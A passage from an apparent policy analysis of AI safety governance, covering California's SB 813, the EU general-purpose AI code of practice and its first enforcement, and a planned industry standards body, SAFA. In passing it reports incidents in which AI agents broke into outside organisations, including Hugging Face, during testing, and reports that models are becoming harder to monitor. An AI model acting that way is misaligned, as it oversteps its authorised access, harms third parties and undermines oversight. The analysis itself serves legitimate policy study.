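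The academics who supported the bill answered that government agencies cannot keep up with AI and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to elected officials. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already take a good standard into account, so immunity would matter most when the standard was bad. The industry's main lobbies also opposed the bill, despite its offer of near-total immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's terms unclear, and the trade group TechNet worried that companies would have too little say in the standards.

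McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. The version that became law in September 2026 dropped the presumption too. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the text, a state agency must write criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, but developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan's *CA SB813*).

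The law neither pays developers nor limits them, which helps explain its broad support. It may still be useful, because a council or a later law could require audits by organisations that the state has already vetted. McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced in June 2026 that they were amending SB 813 to work with her AB 1405, a bill to enrol AI auditors with the state (MLex (2026)). The weak point is that a company can choose and pay its own auditor, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The Gujarat trial showed how badly auditors can perform when the firms they inspect choose and pay them.

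Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 and offers no protection from lawsuits in return, which suggests that a state does not need to offer it to get audits. If a government gives this protection, it should get something it can't easily impose, such as a delay before the riskiest models come into use. The protection should be partial, like the presumption of due care, and should end as soon as inspectors prove a breach.

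### One national rule as payment

Developers also want Congress to replace the states' AI laws with a single federal rule. This would cost the federal budget nothing and leave victims free to sue, so in those respects it is a better incentive than immunity.

Most of its value lies in protecting developers from stricter laws that states have not passed yet. Suppose complying with the existing state laws costs a developer $30 million a year. Saving that would not make up for a week's delay to a model that earns $1 billion a month.

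That protection removes the threat that makes developers bargain, so it should come only after the council has written its limit. Congress could preserve the threat even then by offering the single rule only to developers that hold a current federal licence and obey the limit. A developer that broke the limit or gave up its licence would face every state's law again, which would act as a penalty. For this to work, the states would have to keep their laws in force and their enforcement staff in place even while most large developers were exempt. They might well lose interest, so Congress could pay them to stay ready.

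## Assessing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union already has AI safety rules that developers helped to shape and that are based on a law. Its AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how those companies can meet the duties. Nobody voted on the code and no association committed its members to it, so it did not come from a corporatist bargaining body in the strict sense. But its drafters faced the same decisions a council would, starting with what would happen if the talks failed.

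### The law behind the code

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

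The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The code specifies some of this, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a developer that follows the code is obeying the Act. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A developer that does not sign has to prove its compliance some other way.

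The threat behind the talks was very strong. The Act was already in force when drafting began in September 2024, and the duties would apply from August 2025 with or without a code. If the drafters had not produced an adequate text by then, the Commission could have written common rules itself. In the bargaining model, *q* was therefore close to 1, so a developer should have accepted a code that cost it nearly as much as the law would.

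But the law's duties are mostly procedural. They require a developer to assess and reduce risks, which the leading companies already said they did, and no article sets a level of risk at which a model must stay off the market. So the shadow of hierarchy could push developers toward stricter procedures, but it gave them little reason to accept a ceiling on risk.

### Who wrote it

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups. Nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the chapter on safety and security. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on successive drafts. Developers neither chose the authors nor voted on the text, so they had less formal control than the asbestos producers had over the French committee. Participants from universities and civil society also had no vote,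 so they could not stop the authors from weakening a clause.

When the third draft appeared in March 2025, the European Commission offered dedicated workshops to model providers and to representatives of the member states. The chairs planned further workshops for civil society and for companies that build products on other firms' models.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that this arrangement favoured the industry. Drawing on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers, they concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews 2025). According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in one of the papers. In June the groups complained of conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman,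 who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025)). That month Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, added that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting ended.

The chairs describe the process differently. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they worked through several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and had to make "difficult trade-offs" within legal constraints. They call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They were judging their own work, but the same statement warns that the Commission's AI Office has too few people to enforce the rules.

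Both accounts can be true. The Commission announced the separate workshops, so developers' extra access needs no further proof. The workshops also had a reasonable purpose, because developers know best how they test their models. It is harder to establish whether the access changed the text.

### Three drafts and a final text

The drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Four provisions show how the text changed from draft to draft.

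| Provision | Starting point | Final text of July 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every developer must assess | Large-scale discrimination was on the list in the first two drafts | Four named risks, without discrimination, plus a duty to look for others | Weakened, then partly restored |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required in the third draft, over industry objections | Required, with two exceptions | Held |
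| Deadlines for reporting incidents | The Act says only "without undue delay" | Two to 15 days | Tighter than the Act |
| Performance indicators | Attached to the duties in the second draft | None since the third draft | Weakened |

The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The drafters argued that developers cannot foresee every use of a general model, so the companies that build products on it should answer for human rights violations. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, civil society groups called this a "downgrading" of fundamental rights. The final text requires developers to look for further risks in five areas, including fundamental rights. But the developer decides which of these risks count as systemic, and a risk qualifies only if it is specific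 to the most advanced capabilities.

This change matters little to someone worried mainly about catastrophes, because the four named risks cover the worst cases. It matters more as evidence about bargaining, since the industry avoided a firm duty to address the harm its products were already most likely to cause.

The requirement for outside evaluation survived stronger opposition. Industry bodies called the third draft's external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and some in the industry wanted the code only to encourage them. The Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, so the code is stricter than the law. Under the final text, qualified independent evaluators must assess a model unless it is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future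 of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025).

After release, developers must give independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms come close to the legal safe harbour that researchers asked developers for in 2024, and would also rule out an open-ended veto over an evaluator's findings on a released model.

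The developer still picks the evaluators and writes the criteria for choosing them. The code bars evaluators from depending financially on the developer, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The first exception also has a loophole, because a model released before the code was published can serve as the safe comparison without having gone through a full assessment under the code.

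**The deadline for reporting an incident** depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Three of these match the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and the code's drafters added the cybersecurity deadline. The code is stricter than California's law, which does not count a theft of model weights as an incident if it injures nobody. But developers need not report a near miss unless it is connected with a serious incident.

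The removal of the performance indicators best supports the campaigners' complaint. The indicators disappeared from the third draft after Meta attacked the second. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the third draft drew on feedback that had led to "substantial changes". The timing does not prove that lobbying caused the removal, which may have had another reason, since an indicator for an untested method can be worse than none. But without the indicators, it is harder for an outsider to tell whether a developer has met a duty or only written about it. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). He was arguing that they had no excuse left for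 breaking the code, so he had some reason to stress the concessions.

Developers therefore seem to have won only part of what they wanted. The code kept the duties they complained about most openly, probably because independent authors drafted it.

### The missing number

The code's most important choice is to let signatories decide whether their own models are too dangerous. They must define tiers for each risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and say which tiers are acceptable. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risk acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards or keep the model off the market, and then assess it again.

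This promise is firmer than some of the developers' own policies. It has no exception for a race against a careless rival, whereas Anthropic cited such a race when, in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause. But the developer writes the criteria and may revise them if it explains the change and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A company that wanted to proceed could therefore raise a risk tier without breaking the promise.

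Germany's limits for carcinogens rest on a risk level that a whole committee agreed on, whereas under the European code each company estimates the risk, chooses the limit and applies it. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", so two developers could give the same rating to very different risks. The code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, but the margin need only be "appropriate".

The drafters had a fair excuse for letting companies set the tiers, since no accepted risk curve for AI exists yet. But they could have asked the Commission or a panel of experts to set them instead, which would not have required a curve.

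### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

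An earlier copy of the European Commission list had 28 names. Eight have since left and one has joined. None of the eight was a leading developer, and the safety chapter concerns very few firms, so their departure is weak evidence about support for that chapter. The chairs assumed that only five to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. They warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to narrow it, because a small office cannot supervise that many closely.

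A firm that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. This is the code's main advantage over Responsible Care, under which a chemical company that stayed out of the association had no obligations. Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI if it offers an equally capable model in Europe. By not signing, it gives up only the reduced paperwork and greater legal certainty that the Commission promises signatories. The Act also lets the Commission give a code general validity across the Union, much as a Dutch minister extends a collective agreement, but the Commission still describes this code as voluntary.

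Coverage is weaker before a model reaches the market, because the Act exempts research, testing and development at that stage. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face began in such a test, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers argue the exemption puts such testing beyond the Act. The code, by contrast, applies throughout a model's life, including development. If the lawyers are right, a signatory could break the code's rules on development without breaking the Act. The Commission can answer that a developer who ignores what happened in testing has not properly assessed the model's risks, but no court has decided the point.

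### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order safety measures, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Detailed rules on testing models, appointing independent experts and imposing fines followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

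The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. On its help page, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool, and says it may use formal powers where these are not enough. It has moved beyond talks in at least some cases:

- On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).
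- In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Constantin adds that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found them insufficient.
- In November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

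This is quick work for a new regulator, and the rejection of the voluntary papers matters most. An American evaluator who finds a developer's answers inadequate can usually only complain, whereas the AI Office can compel better ones. But asking questions is the mildest of its powers. In late November, three civil society groups, backed by two members of the European Parliament, were still urging EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and market bans. They also noted that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

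The AI Office, which checks compliance, has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The chairs had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. With five to 15 providers to watch, the unit has between two and eight people for each, which might be enough to read reports carefully but not to work inside every company all year. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Staff at AI companies can also report breaches anonymously through a channel the Commission opened in November 2025 (Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

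The fine is far larger than those in California and New York. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. By the deterrence condition, if the AI Office proves one breach in five and punishes one proven breach in five, the expected fine is €60 million, which just outweighs a saving of €50 million from skipped tests. Deterring a developer that gains €1 billion by releasing a model a month early would take a fine of more than €25 billion. The power to take a model off the market is the stronger deterrent, because a developer could lose all its European sales.

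The Commission may hesitate to use either power against American companies. When it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms and warned of major consequences, Soares reports. Supporters of the Act say the rules will lose credibility if the Commission never imposes a penalty. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI thinks the first three to six months are likely to shape enforcement for years.

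### Dates, and the standards that could replace the code

The code came out ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. That July a group of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act, and the Commission refused. It later postponed other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The rules for most high-risk AI systems, originally due in August 2026, will now start in December 2027, and those for systems that are part of regulated products will start in August 2028 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The enforcement date for providers of general-purpose models did not change.

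Those providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Models already on the market before that August have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In their statement, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the chapter covers. All three were on sale before the cut-off, so the Commission may be unable to enforce the rules against them for most of their commercial lives. The harm is probably small, since newer and more dangerous models don't get this extra time.

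The code could also weaken if European standards bodies replace it with a standard of their own. The Act lets providers rely on the code only until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission has requested and formally accepted. Most are written by CEN and CENELEC, private associations made up mainly of national standards organisations, and many of their experts come from companies. A firm that complies with a harmonised standard gets a full presumption of conformity, which the code does not provide.

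Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private standards as a realistic second-best way to govern AI, because the people who write them know the technology and can update them faster than a legislature. They concede that standards are not binding and that industry may capture the process, though they think good design can manage both problems. In Europe, the Act gives standards legal effect, which largely solves the first problem but makes capture more dangerous. The process has also been slow. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in 2023, and the standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission tied its proposed delay of the rules for those systems partly to whether the standards were ready. An industry that writes the standards can therefore gain time by writing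 them slowly.

For general-purpose models, slow standards would do less damage because the code stays in place until a standard replaces it. The code also keeps pace with the field to some extent, since it calls for methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. The chairs also wanted a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A future standard should be at least as strict as the code on outside evaluation and incident reporting, and the Commission can refuse to accept a weaker one.

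## Assessing the standards authority planned by the leading AI developers

In Europe, legislators passed a law first, and developers then helped to fill in the details. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying the reverse in the United States, where no federal law limits how dangerous their models may be. They plan to set safety standards through a body of their own, and a later law could adopt those standards. At first they wanted the government to oversee the body, but by late September 2026 they were planning to go ahead without government oversight.

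### How the government dropped out

On 17 June, President Trump, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch on AI in Evian, France. On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body modelled on FINRA. Within a week, the Trump administration was considering its own version, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In the Treasury's version, an independent regulator would vet the safety of AI models with input from industry.

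The administration drafted an executive order. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The draft order did not win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

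In Sweden in the 1930s, the prospect of a law pushed unions and employers into talks. With the AI standards authority, the government is waiting for the developers to agree, so a company that opposes rules benefits from every month the others spend negotiating.

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies had started talking before 12 September, when Dario Amodei called on AI developers to pace their work and coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, Altman promised a slower pace at his company and asked for common standards, both within countries and between them.

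A day later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would set up the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). By early December, no launch, charter or list of members had become public. The companies' target extends into 2027, so this does not necessarily mean the plan has failed.

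### What Hassabis proposed

Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would cover developers based on what their models can do. It would choose benchmarks and a threshold, and any model above the threshold would count as "frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not the developer published its weights. Models below the threshold, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. This would reach more firms than a voluntary association if a law made the tests compulsory.

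Hassabis wants the body to update the threshold for testing as AI improves, which could exempt dangerous models. Suppose only the best three models reach the threshold, and the body raises it every quarter. A model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself might be above the threshold in January and below it in October, when ten firms have one like it. All ten firms could then release these models untested, though they would be just as dangerous. Hassabis may only have meant that the tests should get harder, but the body should still tie the threshold to a dangerous ability and not to a model's rank.

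Hassabis wants independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, but he did not say how many or who would appoint them. Industry would provide most of the funding, which would have to be substantial to attract skilled staff and pay for computing power. He did not propose a levy. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes a test result can pay less the next year.

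At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests. The body would consult developers on the first tests, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

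Hassabis thought that the rules could quickly become formal once the tests had proved "effective and robust", and that a frontier model would then have to pass the tests before its developer could sell it in the United States. This requirement is the strongest part of the proposal, because a firm that failed would lose access to its main market. But he set no date, and did not say who would judge whether the tests were good enough. A developer that expects to fail can always find a flaw in a test, so without a deadline the voluntary stage could last for years.

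Hassabis also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". He did not specify who would decide that it was necessary, on what evidence, or how anyone would check that developers had slowed down. Tests before release would not be enough to check this, since a developer could obey every release rule and keep training more capable models in private.

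The same gap affects safety more generally. The AI Security Institute, the British government's research body on AI risks, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review in the 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

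### What the three companies are planning

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments.

SAFA could matter most by turning the companies' safety policies into a common standard that none of them could change alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have each loosened their own policies without needing any outsider's agreement, and a common standard would be harder to weaken. But the three companies have different policies, and the easiest standard for them to agree on is whatever the least demanding policy already requires.

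The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that has funded the campaign against strict state rules on AI. The working group has also discussed other people for the top posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, investor David Friedberg, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. It has considered two scientific advisers: Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI. The group had not contacted all the candidates, and some may no longer be under consideration.

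A respected leader could restrain the companies by threatening to resign in public. But that threat can work only once, and the companies can reduce the risk of facing it by choosing a leader who is unlikely to make it.

Most of the decisions that would determine whether SAFA could bind its members were still open in the last detailed reports:

- **Membership.** The working group had not decided who could join. It expected Meta and many developers of open models to be outside the first round of assessments, though SAFA could include them if their models reached its threshold.
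- **Testing.** CAISI already tests some models. Some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for the job and wanted SAFA to add tests, but they had not agreed on how to divide the work.
- **Penalties.** The plan's enforcement powers were not public, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, pointed out.
- **Votes.** The reports named candidates for chief executive, chair and adviser, but no voting rules and no seats for the public.
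- **Slowdowns.** SAFA's reported functions do not include the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis wanted.

A purely private SAFA would avoid the complaint in Alpine Securities' lawsuit, which accuses FINRA of exercising government power with too little supervision. But FINRA's protection from competition law depends on the SEC's supervision. If SAFA's members agreed to delay their models, they would have no such protection unless Congress passed the exemption that the developers want.

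### The pledges made in the meantime

While SAFA remained a plan, developers supported three other documents.

| Pledge | Who backed it | What it promises | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Joint Commitment, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Independent audits and internal controls | No legal penalty, since the commitments are "morally binding" |
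| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents | No known penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part in the talks | Ten general principles | Nothing |

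Trump published the first of these as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In the four-point accord, companies promise to monitor what their models can do (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reduces the terms to three instructions to the companies: press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Meta and Nvidia signed, although their chief executives had opposed new rules a few weeks earlier, which suggests that they expected little burden from the commitment.

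Even so, it is the easiest of the three to check. An outsider can find out whether a company has had an independent audit, though not whether the audit was any good. The Paris Call is vaguer, because a company can decide for itself that outside testing is not "appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

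The Dumfries House Principles can't serve as a limit because they contain no duty that a company could clearly break. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles held in Scotland in September. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), they call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", for human control and for a fair sharing of benefits. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the talks, states in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists caution at the frontier among them, but a company that doubled its pace could still call itself cautious. The principles may still influence what people expect of developers.

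Earlier pledges give some idea of how well companies keep such promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023. On average, the companies earned about half the possible points overall and only 17 percent for protecting their models' weights. The scores rest on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they reported, but promises are hard to enforce when outsiders can't see whether companies keep them.

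Google faced no penalty when it was accused of breaking a safety commitment. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assess their models' risks. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro but took about three weeks to publish even a short safety document. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

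Companies may face some legal risk even under a voluntary pledge. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its safeguards. Both kinds of case depend on a promise specific enough to show that the company broke it, so the Joint Commitment's audits create more of this risk than the Dumfries principles do.

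### How the plan scores

The table scores Hassabis's July proposal and the September plan for SAFA against the steps that the earlier cases suggest. A 2 means a plan carries out the step as firmly as the best of those cases, a 1 means it carries out part of the step, and a 0 means it carries out none of it or the companies have not decided.

| Step | Hassabis, July | SAFA, September | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
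| The members bear enough of the harm to want the limit | 0 | 0 | Both rely on a handful of developers, while most victims of an accident would be outsiders |
| Failure to agree costs the industry something | 1 | 0 | Hassabis expected a law to follow but gave no date. The White House is now waiting for the companies, and state laws cost them little |
| People with opposing interests hold votes | 1 | 0 | Hassabis wanted independent experts on the board. The three companies are choosing SAFA's leaders themselves |
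| Outsiders estimate the risk before the parties bargain | 1 | 0 | Hassabis wanted the body eventually to write secret tests without the developers. Neither plan names an acceptable level of risk |
| The limit applies to every firm | 1 | 0 | Hassabis would cover all frontier models sold in the United States once the tests became compulsory. SAFA would probably begin without Meta |
| Inspectors can find breaches, and someone punishes them | 1 | 1 | Hassabis would block the sale of a model that failed, but nobody would inspect its development. SAFA would have auditors and incident reports but no known penalties |
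| The dates and payments resist delay | 0 | 0 | Neither plan sets a date for its first compulsory duty |

Hassabis's proposal scores 5 out of 14 and SAFA scores 1. Some of these scores are debatable. Someone who trusts Barnes or Christiano to stand up to the companies might give SAFA another point for its leadership, and several of the zeros reflect decisions the companies could still make well. The totals also overstate the strength of any plan with one fatal gap, because a body could do well on six steps and still fail if it had no way to punish a breach.

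The missing penalty matters because a rule deters a breach only when the expected loss exceeds the gain. Suppose a new model would earn a developer an extra $500 million a month, and SAFA asks for a 60-day wait before release. Ignoring the wait would earn the developer $1 billion, and if SAFA has no fines, the developer risks only its good standing. Suppose also that the developer has annual sales of $12 billion, and that losing SAFA's approval would cost it a tenth of those sales for a year. That $1.2 billion loss would deter an open breach. But if auditors catch a secret breach only one time in four, the expected loss is $300 million, which is too little to deter it.

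SAFA would therefore depend on the developers' customers valuing its approval. Banks, hospitals and governments might require it, as some already require security certificates from their software suppliers. But they would do so to protect themselves, and might not mind if a developer skipped a waiting period meant to protect other people.

### The case for starting anyway

SAFA's supporters can point out that a private body can start sooner and move faster than a government. The European Union took almost two years to go from drafting its code to enforcing the duties behind it. Hassabis wants the tests updated every quarter at first, a pace few legislatures or agencies could match. Because Congress is unlikely to pass a strict law soon, the realistic alternative to SAFA may be no common standard.

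They can also argue that the companies know more than the state. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier holds that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks or judging whether developers' safeguards are adequate. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under the White House's control. The worry about White House control is serious. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models, so a regulator that answers to the president could punish companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

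The worry is a reason to give the regulator some independence from the president, not to do without a regulator. The companies' plan also differs somewhat from Gadinis's independent standards, since their own working group is designing the body and choosing its leaders.

The third argument is that a law could later adopt the standards SAFA writes, as has happened in accounting. Since 1973 the SEC has recognised the standards of a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, and in 2002 Congress made listed companies fund it. The AI Security Institute similarly hopes that best practice will later inform formal standards, though it does not want to impose requirements itself. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Joint Commitment as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves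 important questions open.

A standard can have some legal effect before a law adopts it. After an accident, a developer that fell short of a standard it helped to write would find it harder to claim in court that it had taken reasonable care. Judges can also find that meeting the industry's standard was not enough. In a 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their boats had no working radios, although few tug owners supplied them. Such liability would help victims of accidents small enough for compensation to cover, but it would do much less about a catastrophe.

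### The case against

Some critics, including Aidan Gomez of Cohere and developers of open models, fear that SAFA will keep competitors out. If its three founders decide what a safe model is, they can choose tests that suit their own systems and that smaller firms cannot afford. Hassabis's exemption for models below the threshold would protect most small firms, but not one about to catch up with the leaders.

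Others think SAFA will be too weak to protect the public. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. American auditing is a good example, and it is directly relevant to SAFA's plan to set qualifications for auditors. Until 2002, the large accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time that Enron, whose false accounts Andersen had approved, went bankrupt. Congress then created a public board with its own inspectors and the power to fine auditors.

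Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, was also sceptical. 李 reports this person's view that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Forum already lets its members share good practice, so SAFA would be worth founding only if it added some kind of compulsion.

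The Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator, co-written by the director of the Brookings Institution's AI initiative, takes a middle position. It expects industry and the administration to converge on a FINRA-style body, and early design choices to decide whether that body works. SAFA would not meet the article's conditions if its founders paid for the work of defining "safe", or if it both set the standards and ran the tests.

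Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group Brad Carson heads, proposes a full alternative in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). A federal regulator would set the standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's own analysis and independent research. No standard could fall below a level already set. If a threat developed faster than the rules could be updated, the government could intervene under an emergency power, with prompt review by a court. The floor would prevent the sort of loosening OpenAI and Anthropic have done. It could also make a regulator reluctant to set a strict standard on thin evidence, because a mistake would be permanent. A milder version would require more votes to loosen a limit than to tighten it.

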